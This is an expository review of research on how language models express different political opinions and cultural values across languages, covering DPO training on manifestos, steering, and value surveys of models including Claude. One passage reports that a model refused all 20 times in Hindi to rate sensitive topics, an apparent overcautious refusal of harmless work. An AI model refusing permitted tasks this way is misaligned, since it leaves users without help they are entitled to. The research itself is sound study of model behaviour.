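Developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests in every language, but they may not want its political opinions to be the same in each one. A 2023 Pew survey found that people's average position on the left-right scale varies considerably between European countries. Weeber and colleagues tested whether language models show similar differences when they answer in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They then used English training data to shift two models' political opinions to the left or right, and measured the effect in the other four languages.

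### Similar opinions before training

The researchers gave 15 models 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that compare a person's policy views with those of political parties. The models had to agree or disagree with each statement in all five languages.

Models often change their answers when the wording changes slightly, so the team first checked which of them had stable opinions. They worded each statement six ways, including three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite, and used 12 versions of the instructions. They collected 30 answers to every combination, or 516,240 answers per model in each language. A model that consistently supports a wealth tax, for example, should agree that the country needs one and disagree that it doesn't, whichever answer the prompt lists first. Only six models passed at least half of these stability tests on average: Phi-3.5,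 Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These six models mostly leaned left, and significant differences were much more common between models than between languages. Their overall left–right position did not differ significantly from English in any of the other four languages. On individual issues, the models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When each model was considered separately, three of the six gave significantly different answers in different languages on the environment or the welfare state.

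The tests could have missed moderate differences, because only 16 of the statements were about migration and 19 about law and order. Agreement between languages can also depend on the prompt. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 showed no clear differences between English, Spanish and French under neutral prompts, but differences appeared when it answered as a supporter of various Argentine political movements.

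Newer models don't seem to reproduce the differences between real electorates either. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referendums to leading models in the country's four languages. The gaps between the models' German and French answers were not clearly related to the voting gaps between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, although 48 referendums is a small sample.

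### Training on party manifestos

A model that gives similar answers in five languages may have one shared opinion or a separate, matching opinion in each language. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues tried to change a model's opinions in English and checked whether they also changed in the other four languages. They took sentences from election manifestos originally written in English by parties in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. The Manifesto Project, which collects such documents, had already labelled each sentence by topic. Two annotators decided how each label related to eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For example, they marked "market regulation" as opposing liberal economic policy, which makes it a left-wing position.

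The team then drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements at random. They turned each statement into two prompts, one for each order of the possible answers, which gave 20,000 examples. In the left-wing dataset, the preferred answers agreed with the left-wing statements and disagreed with the right-wing ones. In the right-wing dataset, the preferred answers were reversed. Half of the preferred answers in each dataset expressed agreement, so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

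The researchers used DPO with LoRA adapters to train left-wing and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. On most issues the models moved in the intended direction, and they moved about as far in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English. The Phi-3.5 versions did not differ significantly between languages on any issue. After right-wing training, Llama's answers differed significantly between languages on the welfare state and slightly on restrictive financial policy. When the researchers instead chose statements by the Manifesto Project's own left–right scale, the effects were weaker, perhaps because this brought in many topics unrelated to the test.

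Right-wing training changed the models much more than left-wing training did. They started on the left, so they had more room to move right. A model's score is roughly the share of its answers on the right minus the share on the left. If 80% of its answers are left-wing and 20% are right-wing, its score is −0.6, so training could lower it by at most 0.4 but raise it by up to 1.6.

The manifesto datasets were one-sided, with every preferred answer pushing the same way, and this probably mattered too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B different leanings towards Democratic or Republican opinions, then trained them further with DPO. Training on an even mixture of opinions left each version close to where it had started. The most partisan versions returned to balance only when a clear majority of the answers opposed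 their leaning.

### Free writing and unclear answers

The training prompts used the same templates as the test, so the models might have learned how to answer agree-or-disagree questions rather than a political outlook. To check this, Weeber and colleagues had the models write short opinionated statements on 12 pairs of alternatives, such as privatisation and public ownership. A larger Llama model rated the texts. The left-trained models wrote the most left-wing texts and the right-trained models wrote the least left-wing ones, though almost all the models leaned left.

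This makes it unlikely that the models learned only a test format. But the team averaged the ratings for each model, so the results don't show whether free writing changed as much in Italian as in English. The evidence that the opinions spread evenly comes from the agree-or-disagree questions.

Even there, the languages did not fare equally well. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell more in the other languages than in English:

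| Language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover all six stable models, while the later ones cover only the trained versions. The researchers suggest that the trained models may sometimes have replied in English, as other models did after English detoxification. Unclear answers could also have hidden differences between the languages if they were more common on some issues than on others.

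### What follows for language-specific alignment

The near-uniform change across the five languages is good evidence that they share whatever the English training altered. If the training had changed only a separate English opinion, the German answers would have stayed the same. The change is weaker evidence that the languages shared the model's original opinions. Suppose a model had a separate opinion in each language, each with a score of −0.5, and English training added 0.6 to every score because the internal vectors for the five languages are similar. All five scores would rise to 0.1, just as they would if the model had one shared opinion. Researchers could test for this possibility by finding the parts of the model that produce its original opinion in German and checking whether disabling them changes its answers in English.

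Weeber and colleagues conclude that building training data for each language in isolation is not enough, and that reliable alignment in individual languages is inherently challenging. Their experiment strongly supports the first conclusion, at least for related languages, so someone who adjusts a model's opinions in English also has to check its answers in German. It provides less evidence about how hard it would be to separate the languages, because none of the runs tried to keep the German answers unchanged or to teach opposite opinions in two languages.

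The experiment also covered only two small models and five European languages with plenty of training text. The researchers think languages with less text are unlikely to behave differently from English. The results for refusals and detoxification give some reason to doubt this, since English training often had its weakest effects in languages with little text. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports models' average political stance in each language, and the confidence intervals for the same five languages overlapped. The averages for Amharic and Northern Sotho were on the opposite side of neutral from English. The models may have understood those two languages poorly, but either way their answers did not follow the English ones.

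*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that political changes made in English can spread even to an unrelated language. The researchers used steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They derived political vectors from English texts and applied them to a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The vectors also shifted the model's politics in Turkish, which is unrelated to English, and in Romanian, Slovenian and French, though the model more often failed to give valid answers in these languages than in English.

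*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured how predictable the texts of different political parties were to models in 36 languages. Each model's pattern was very consistent across languages, which the paper takes as a sign that the languages share political features. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian still stayed closer to that corner than to the authoritarian right. Neither study trained the models, so neither can rule out that a model has separate opinions in each language that happen to match.

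### Cultural values after training in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) found a much less uniform effect in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They used mT5, a multilingual model that learns by filling gaps in text, and mainly its smallest version, which has 300 million parameters. They continued the gap-filling training on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, and those from each source had the same content in all four languages. For comparison, they also trained on English news articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News.

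They then tested the model in 13 languages, including German, Greek, Tagalog and Urdu, with 237 items based on the World Values Survey. One item was "It is ___ to do interesting work", and the model's answer was whichever word it gave the higher probability, "important" or "unimportant".

After training on 2,000 sentences, between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the text and the languages. The language of the question had more effect than the language of the training on how many answers changed and in which direction. For example, training on the Bible brought the German answers closer to those of survey respondents in Germany, raising the correlation by 0.11 on average, but moved the Vietnamese answers further from those of people in Vietnam, lowering the correlation by 0.14. The researchers suspect that the model stores cultural values separately for each language, because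 shared values should have changed more similarly.

Training on several languages at once best preserved the differences between cultures. Choenni and colleagues compared training on 10,000 sentences in one language with training on 2,500 in each of the four languages. For each version of the model, they calculated how similar its answers were in every pair of test languages, then compared these similarities with those between people in the corresponding countries. The match was best after the mixed training. After training in a single language, the answers in the 13 test languages became very similar.

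That last result shows that the two studies agree more than they first appear to, since in both, training in one language reduced the differences between the others. But mixed training improved only the pattern of similarities between countries. The model's answers still correlated poorly with those of real people, so it did not represent national values accurately.

### Why the two studies differ

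The experiments have so little in common that several explanations are possible:

| | Weeber and colleagues | Choenni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | two chat models, the larger with 8 billion parameters | mT5, mainly with 300 million parameters |
| Training task | choose the preferred political answer | fill gaps in ordinary or religious text |
| Main training languages | English | Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Russian |
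| Test languages | five, all western European | 13, from Europe and Asia |
| Subject | government policy | values such as work, religion and trust |

The training task probably matters most. Each of the 20,000 manifesto examples showed which political answer to prefer, whereas a Bible verse rarely indicates whether interesting work is important. Many of the changes in mT5 may therefore be side effects of disturbing a small model. Choenni and colleagues found signs of this when they traced each changed answer to the training sentences that had influenced it most. When training in different languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of one another. If the model had been learning values from the verses' content, the same verses should have mattered in Korean and Russian. Training on articles from Reuters, the most politically neutral of the three news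 sources, also tended to change more answers than training on articles from the *New Yorker* or Fox News.

The mT5 answers may also have been unstable from the start. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the smallest mT5, failed the stability tests in the manifesto study. A model that barely prefers "important" to "unimportant" can switch its answer after almost any training, and there is no reason for such switches to match across languages.

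Weeber and colleagues suggest that the subject could matter, and a later study, *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), gives this some support. Labat, Ollion and Yvon asked seven fairly consistent models 24 questions from the European Values Study in eight European languages, using human translations. Each model answered every question 5,760 times, with details such as the order of the answers varied. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the manifesto experiment, rejected the idea of favouring men over women for jobs in all eight languages. But when asked whether adult children have a duty to care for ailing parents, it mostly agreed in three languages and mostly disagreed in five.

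Labat and colleagues found the same division in the other models. The models gave nearly the same answers across languages to questions about sex discrimination and same-sex parents, but their answers to several questions about work and family duties varied more. The researchers suggest that safety training may have imposed uniform answers on subjects where an opinion could harm a group. If so, English training might also make opinions about family duties more uniform, but nobody seems to have tested this. A useful test would be to train Llama 3.1 with DPO on English answers about family duties, then question it in western European and Asian languages.

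### Is English a special source?

Weeber and colleagues trained only in English, so they can't tell whether German or Korean manifestos would have had the same effect. They consider whether English acts as a first language inside the model because it dominates the training text, or whether all the languages are so closely connected that training in any of them changes the rest.

Under the inner-product argument, training in German should change English about as much as training in English changes German, because the similarity between two vectors of equal length is the same in both directions. English could still be the best source if it is more similar to the other languages than they are to one another. Suppose English has a similarity of 0.8 to both German and Korean, while German and Korean have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. An English update that changes a neuron's activation by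 1.0 in English then changes it by 0.8 in German and Korean. A German update of the same size changes it by 0.8 in English but only 0.6 in Korean.

Evidence from other kinds of training shows that English is not the only effective source. Training on harmless Hindi examples made Llama 3.2 1B more compliant with dangerous requests in English. In mT5, training on English news changed about as many answers as training on Wikipedia text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. *GRPO Beyond English* found that training on Spanish puzzles raised scores more than training on English puzzles did in all nine of the other training languages, from Chinese to Swahili. The average gain was 22.6 percentage points for Spanish and 21.0 for English. However, puzzles have right answers in a way that questions about tax policy do not, and those models also received a bonus for reasoning in English.

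Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying values. In *MET*, they trained Qwen3-4B on moral dilemmas in each of six languages separately and tested it in all six. The model had to judge whether an action would be acceptable to a particular character, such as someone who values both public ethics and forgiveness. Training in Korean raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi raised the Korean score by the same amount. Transfer was weaker between Korean and Chinese, whose speakers share a Confucian heritage. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Training in English lowered the English score, while training in another language raised it.

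The researchers conclude that transfer follows similarities in grammar and script rather than culture. This result is tentative because the study tested one small model in six languages and the differences were small. The task also measures how well the model applies someone else's values, not which values it expresses as its own. But if opinions spread the same way, training a model on Korean values could affect its Hindi answers more than its Chinese ones.

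Nobody appears to have repeated the manifesto experiment with training in a language other than English. Researchers could translate the same 20,000 examples into German and Korean, train a separate copy of the model on each of the three versions, and test every copy in all the languages. If training in English spreads better than training in other languages, the English-trained copy's opinions should change most evenly across languages, while the other copies' opinions change mainly in their training language and its closest relatives. If the training language doesn't matter, the three copies should end up with similar opinions in every language. Researchers could then train on manifestos written by German and Korean parties to test whether the origin of the opinions matters as well as the language.

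## Why a model still expresses different values in different languages

Training two models on English manifestos changed their opinions about as much in German or Italian as in English, which suggests that the languages have a lot in common inside the model. Yet the same model still expresses somewhat different values in different languages. This can happen because training can shift the model's opinions by the same amount in every language, leaving the earlier differences in place.

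### Warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in Russian

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) provides evidence from everyday use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations all took place within two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

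A "value" here is something an answer expresses, such as encouragement or accuracy, and Anthropic does not claim that Claude holds values as a person does. The company's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), had found 3,307 of them. The team merged these by hand into 339, then had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation. Finally, they used a statistical method that finds values which tend to appear together and combines them into a few axes. These are the four main axes, with the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way:

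| One end | Languages | Other end | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodation, respect for preferences) | Arabic | Caution (responsible guidance, harm reduction) | English |
| Warmth (positive framing, encouragement) | Hindi, Arabic | Rigour (accuracy, transparency) | English, Russian |
| Depth (nuance, critical thinking) | English | Brevity (compliance, doing only what the user asked) | Arabic |
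| Candour (honesty, admitting uncertainty) | Dutch | Execution (results, optimisation) | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in how they balanced warmth against rigour and candour against execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often praised people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of how good it is.

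The Decoder reports that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's answers that remains after the statistical controls. Averages on the axes also hide a lot of overlap between models. Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. A gap of that size between two languages would be hard to notice in one conversation, but it could affect many people over millions of conversations.

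Hindi speakers might ask for encouragement more often than Russian speakers do, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. But these controls can only remove differences that the labels record. Anthropic notes that a user's age, profession or region may also affect the answers through subtler differences in tone and style. People who write to Claude in Hindi probably differ from those who write in English in many of these ways.

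The labels could also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. It might count an ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, or miss a mild criticism in Arabic. Human reviewers for *Values in the Wild* judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time overall, but mistakes could still be more common in some languages than in others. Anthropic therefore also tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This is a sensible check, since a conversation should keep roughly the same labels in translation, but the company does not rule out some remaining bias. It is therefore more certain that the languages differ than that any particular language is the warmest.

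### The same question in every language

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask a model the same question in each language. Labat and colleagues started with over thirty open models, and most gave unstable answers even when only the format of the question changed. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the five options would give each answer 20% of the time.

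For these seven, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the language of a question and the answer:

$$I(R;L)=H(R)-H(R\mid L)$$

*H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the answer *R*, measured in bits, and *H*(*R* | *L*) is the uncertainty that remains once the language *L* is known. Suppose a model always agreed with a statement in four of the eight languages and always disagreed in the other four. The uncertainty would be 1 bit overall and zero within each language, so the mutual information would be 1 bit. The mutual information would be zero if the language made no difference.

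Averaged over the seven models, the figure was 0.12 bits on whether employers should favour men over women and 0.56 bits on whether people need a job to develop their talents. The highest figure for any one model was 0.88 bits, for the smallest Qwen model on whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents. That model's most common answer was to agree in two languages, disagree in three and stay neutral in three, but the largest Llama model mostly agreed in all eight. The differences therefore depend on the model and the question as well as the language.

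The order of the options also changed the answers, and a model whose opinion on parental care depends on which option comes first doesn't hold that opinion very firmly in any language. Labat and colleagues report that language was more informative than option order, but this holds for all seven models only after adjusting for the number of possible orders (120) and languages (8). Before the adjustment, order was slightly more informative in four of the seven.

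These models date from 2024, but a small informal test in March 2026 found differences in newer ones too. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) rated how important and positive sensitive topics are for society, from 0 to 100. Each model did this 20 times in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for abortion, premarital sex and homosexuality, and higher scores for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable. Sonnet 4.6 scored almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

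In both the European survey and the 2026 test, models gave similar answers in every language on some subjects but not on others. Models in the European survey nearly always agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents, but the newer models' scores for homosexuality in the 2026 test were lower in Arabic. Uniform answers across eight European languages may therefore not extend to Arabic. The 2026 test covered few topics, and small translation differences could explain some of its results.

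### Do the answers match the speakers?

Broader tests suggest that the language of a prompt usually does little to bring a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak it, although the Arabic scores look as if the models were adapting to opinion in Arab countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, pairing each language with one country or region, such as Turkish with Turkey. The questions came from the World Values Survey and from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who compared countries on six dimensions such as individualism.

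The researchers asked each model to answer either as "a human" or as a person from a named country. They then calculated how strongly the differences between the model's answers correlated with the differences between people in those countries:

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
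| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country in an English prompt did, but mostly in ways unrelated to real differences between countries. For example, when the models answered World Values Survey questions in Russian, their answers correlated at 0.76 with Germans' answers and only 0.23 with Russians'. On average, answers to prompts in the other ten languages matched Russian opinion better than answers to prompts in Russian did.

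Whatever the language, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. When no country was named, the average correlations for these four were between 0.68 and 0.75, and no other country exceeded 0.35. Japanese respondents answered these questions quite similarly to respondents in the other three countries. The models' answers also varied much less than people's on some moral questions. For example, relative to the average, people's views on whether homosexuality is justifiable varied about six times as much between countries as the models' answers did between languages.

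Naming a country in the prompt matched people's answers better than changing the language did, but not reliably. When English prompts asked for an Indian's answers, the responses had a correlation of 0.20 with those of real Indians. Asking for an Arab's answers instead raised the correlation with real Indians' answers to 0.57. Some answers were caricatures. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, gave its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade".

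Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, designed a more direct test of where a model's values come from. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mostly in one country. If a model's values come from its pretraining text, its answers in Danish should resemble the views of Danes. If they come from fine-tuning, which is mostly in English, its answers should be closer to American views.

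The researchers prompted three Gemma and three OpenAI models to simulate surveying ten random people on a topic. They asked indirectly because models tend to agree too readily when asked for their own opinion. They then compared the share of simulated people in favour with the share in real surveys. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. The same comparison favoured American opinion for three models in Danish and none in Portuguese, so neither explanation is enough on its own. The method measures a model's predictions of what people would say, which could differ from the opinions it expresses when a user asks for advice.

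Better language skills didn't consistently help models match local opinion. The Gemma models matched it better as their skills improved, but among the OpenAI models, those with better Dutch matched it less well. How consistently a model answered was a stronger predictor of the match. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey answers, two samples from the same country had correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models were less consistent than this. Such noise limits how well a model can match opinion. If two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.36, its answers in one run would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.6 with people's true average opinions, even if the model were right about them on average. The best match in the study was about 0.4, so some of the shortfall may be noise.

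### Does the developer's country matter more?

Models might express the values of the country where their developers work, whatever language the user writes in. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They tested two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) on 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site. They first prompted the same models to link each statement to Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and four people checked a sample. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with each statement. For example, the American models mostly agreed that governments should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers took as a sign of accepting hierarchy.

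On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. It also tested the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so it can't separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the language.

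The paper's own figures for all four models in English allow a fairer comparison, and they show no clear division by country. These are the average scores on three of the dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Dimension | GPT | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding uncertainty | −0.67 | −0.74 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

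On each of these, GPT was closest to one Chinese model and Llama to the other. Where a company is based may still affect its models, but something else clearly does too.

Negru and colleagues also found few statistically significant differences between the same model's responses to the statements in English and in Chinese. This is only weak evidence that language doesn't matter, because some dimensions had few statements. Long-term orientation had 24, and Qwen's score on it rose from 0.18 in English to 0.73 in Chinese. No Chinese speaker checked the translations, so some of this change could come from how the statements were translated.

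### One shift from three starting points

Differences between languages do not contradict the manifesto experiment, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A survey measures the level of an opinion in each language at one time. The manifesto experiment measured how far training moved it. If training adds the same amount Δ to the score *s* in every language, the gap between any two languages *L* and *M* stays the same:

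$$(s_L+\Delta)-(s_M+\Delta)=s_L-s_M$$

Suppose a model's internal score for agreeing with a statement starts at −1 in Czech, 0 in French and 1 in Russian. The logistic function, which also appears in the DPO loss, turns each score into a probability of agreeing:

| | Czech | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| After adding 1 to every score | 50% | 73% | 88% |
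| After adding 4 to every score | 95% | 98% | 99% |

After the smaller shift, the model agrees more often in all three languages, so the training has spread, but the model still expresses different opinions in Czech and Russian. A researcher would have to measure both the change and the final answers to see both results.

The larger shift makes the answers look almost the same, although the scores are as far apart as at the start. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training made the answers about sex discrimination uniform in the European survey. If so, it may have done this through a similarly large shift. Family duties probably get much less attention in training, so those answers would stay nearer the middle, where small differences in score show up in the answers. A prompt that moved the scores back towards the middle might make the hidden differences visible again.

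The correlations with human surveys also can't reveal a uniform shift in a model's values, because adding the same number to its score for every country leaves the correlation unchanged. English fine-tuning could therefore make a model more individualistic by the same amount in all 11 languages without changing the correlations reported in *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

### Inherited and chosen differences

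A difference between languages can be chosen, meaning that a developer set out to produce it, or inherited, meaning that it came from the training data or training process without anyone deciding on it. The differences in Claude's answers seem to be mostly inherited. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, includes warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages. The researchers write that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose".

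They do not yet know the cause but suggest three possible ones. Some languages have far more training data than others. The kind of data may also differ, with more professional writing in one language and more casual conversation in another. Claude may also have learned real differences in conversational norms, such as a greater expectation of politeness in some languages.

Uneven transfer could create differences between languages even where none existed. Suppose Claude started out equally cautious in English and Arabic, and further training raised its caution by 0.5 in English but only 0.3 in Arabic. Claude would end up 0.2 more cautious in English, although its developers wanted the same increase in every language. Uneven transfer would fit the finding that Claude is most cautious in English. It fits less well with the finding that Claude is most candid in Dutch, so it is unlikely to be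 the whole explanation.

Anthropic could test this by measuring the same model in all 20 languages before and after character training, the stage that shapes its manner and values. Any differences present beforehand must come from earlier stages, such as pretraining, while differences that appear only afterwards would suggest uneven transfer or an effect of the character training data.

Fine-tuning a model in a language does not by itself give the model the values of that language's speakers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that Meta fine-tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese. Yet the model's answers were much closer to those of people in the Netherlands and Japan than to those of people in India and Brazil.

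The clearest deliberate differences in these studies come from prompts that name a country, which don't change the model's weights. Creating a difference through training is harder, even for a developer who has decided how the model should behave in each language. On Anthropic's axes, for example, Claude leans less towards candour in Indonesian than in Dutch. Training Claude to be more candid might shift both languages together and leave the gap between them.

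## Local answers lost when languages are made more alike

People asking in Greek and Korean how much of the human body is water should get the same answer. The right emergency phone number depends on where the person is, and the language of the question may be the only clue. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) calls the first kind of fact universal and the second culturally adaptive. It tests whether making a model's languages more alike improves its universal answers but worsens its local ones.

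### Transfer and localisation

Han and colleagues measured how much each method changed the original model's accuracy on two tests. The transfer score is the change on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The localisation score is the change on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about particular countries and regions, such as which snacks are common among preschool children.

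BLEnD questions normally name the place. The researchers used another model to remove phrases such as "in Greece", so the model under test had to infer the place from the language. They counted the answer from Greece as correct for questions in Greek, the answer from Spain for questions in Spanish, and the answer from Algeria for questions in Arabic. They also tested questions in Korean, Chinese and Indonesian.

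They applied four methods to the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B:

- **Translated instructions:** supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 English instructions and answers, together with their translations.
- **Cross-lingual optimisation:** a variant of DPO that prefers a Korean answer to a Korean prompt over an English one, and the reverse for an English prompt, combined with supervised fine-tuning.
- **Middle-layer training:** fine-tuning on the same translated instructions, alternated with Liu and Niehues's similarity training.
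- **English steering:** adding a vector at layer 20 of 48, the average difference between the model's activations for English questions and for their translations.

These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with the two scores in percentage points:

| Method | Global MMLU | Transfer | BLEnD | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9 | | 47.6 | |
| Translated instructions | 59.7 | +0.9 | 46.9 | −0.7 |
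| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 | +1.9 | 44.3 | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer training | 61.2 | +2.3 | 45.0 | −2.7 |
| English steering | 59.1 | +0.3 | 47.0 | −0.6 |

On average, every method improved transfer and reduced localisation, and the two methods that improved transfer most also reduced localisation most. The losses in localisation varied between languages. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered BLEnD accuracy from 38.9% to 31.7% in Arabic, but only from 58.6% to 57.9% in Chinese.

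About 40% of the BLEnD questions offered a wrong answer associated with the United States or Britain, and the model chose it more often in other languages as training went on.

Greater similarity may not have caused all of this. Three of the methods trained on translated English answers, which could teach the model American content directly. English steering involves no such training, so it is clearer evidence, but its effects were small. Training on translated instructions may also lose more local answers than it appears to, because its learning rate was ten times lower than that of the other two training methods.

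### Why the deeper layers matter

Some loss of local answers is to be expected. Suppose a later layer picks the country from the difference between the vectors for the same question in Korean and in English. If both vectors have length 1 and their similarity is 0.6, their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or about 0.89. If training raises the similarity to 0.95, the length falls to about 0.32, and the same weights produce a signal about a third as strong. The model must still represent the question's language, since it can reply in Korean, but the language now has less influence on which country's facts it gives.

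Han and colleagues plotted the model's vectors in two dimensions to find the layers where this happens. For Global MMLU questions, the vectors for different languages overlapped from the middle layers onwards. For BLEnD questions, they stayed mostly separate in the middle layers, even after training, and began to converge only deeper in the network. Cross-lingual optimisation and middle-layer training strengthened this deeper convergence.

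The researchers then tried to bring back the local answers by steering. Using 100 BLEnD questions, they calculated the average difference between the model's activations with the place named and without it. Adding this local vector while the model answers a question with no place name should push it towards local knowledge. In the model trained on translated instructions, adding the vector at layer 20 raised BLEnD accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, and adding it at layer 28 raised accuracy to 54.5%.

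English steering, by contrast, helped most at layer 20. The angle between the two vectors may explain why the layer matters. In the earlier layers they lie close to the same line, so adding one also moves the activations along the other. Around layer 28 they are nearly at right angles and interfere much less.

### What surgical steering recovers

"Surgical steering" combines the two vectors, adding the English one at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28. It improved both kinds of answer:

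| Model | Global MMLU, before → after | BLEnD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9 → 59.4 | 47.6 → 55.4 |
| Translated instructions | 59.7 → 60.1 | 46.9 → 54.4 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 → 61.0 | 44.3 → 50.9 |

Almost all of the improvement on BLEnD came from the local vector. In the original model, that vector alone raised accuracy to 55.3%, and the English vector added only 0.2 points. In the model with cross-lingual optimisation, adding the English vector lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 50.9%, so the two vectors still interfered somewhat.

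Steering raised the BLEnD score of the model trained by cross-lingual optimisation above that of the unsteered original model. But steering improved the original model even more, widening the gap between the two from 3.4 points to 4.5. Steering therefore helped both models use the language as a clue, but it didn't undo the damage from training.

Han and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that training irretrievably destroys some cultural nuance, because a single vector of fixed strength could fail to recover knowledge that the model still has. A better test would be to ask the trained model the BLEnD questions with the place names left in. If it answered as well as the original model, it would still have the facts and would only have stopped associating the Greek language with Greece.

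The steering results may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers built the local vector from BLEnD questions that named the same countries whose answers the test counted as correct. The vector could therefore push Spanish answers towards Spain in particular, which would not help a Spanish speaker in Peru.

### A British user who writes in Spanish

Losing local answers is a problem only if the answer should depend on the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a case where it should not. A user who has told the model that they are British asks a question about literature, and the model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Resck and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, because the language of the question overrides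 what the user has said about themselves.

They measured the problem in eight languages, again with BLEnD questions stripped of place names. Their measure adapts Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between people who sort items into categories:

$$\kappa_S=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P_o* is the share of language pairs in which the model gives the same answer, and *P_e* is the share expected by chance, given how often the model picks each option overall. If the model answers A in six languages and B in two for every question in a group, 16 of the 28 language pairs agree, so *P_o* is 57%. If *P_e* is 25%, the score is about 0.43. Each unusable answer counts as its own category, so it never matches another answer. Otherwise, a model could appear more consistent by producing nonsense in the languages where its answer would have differed.

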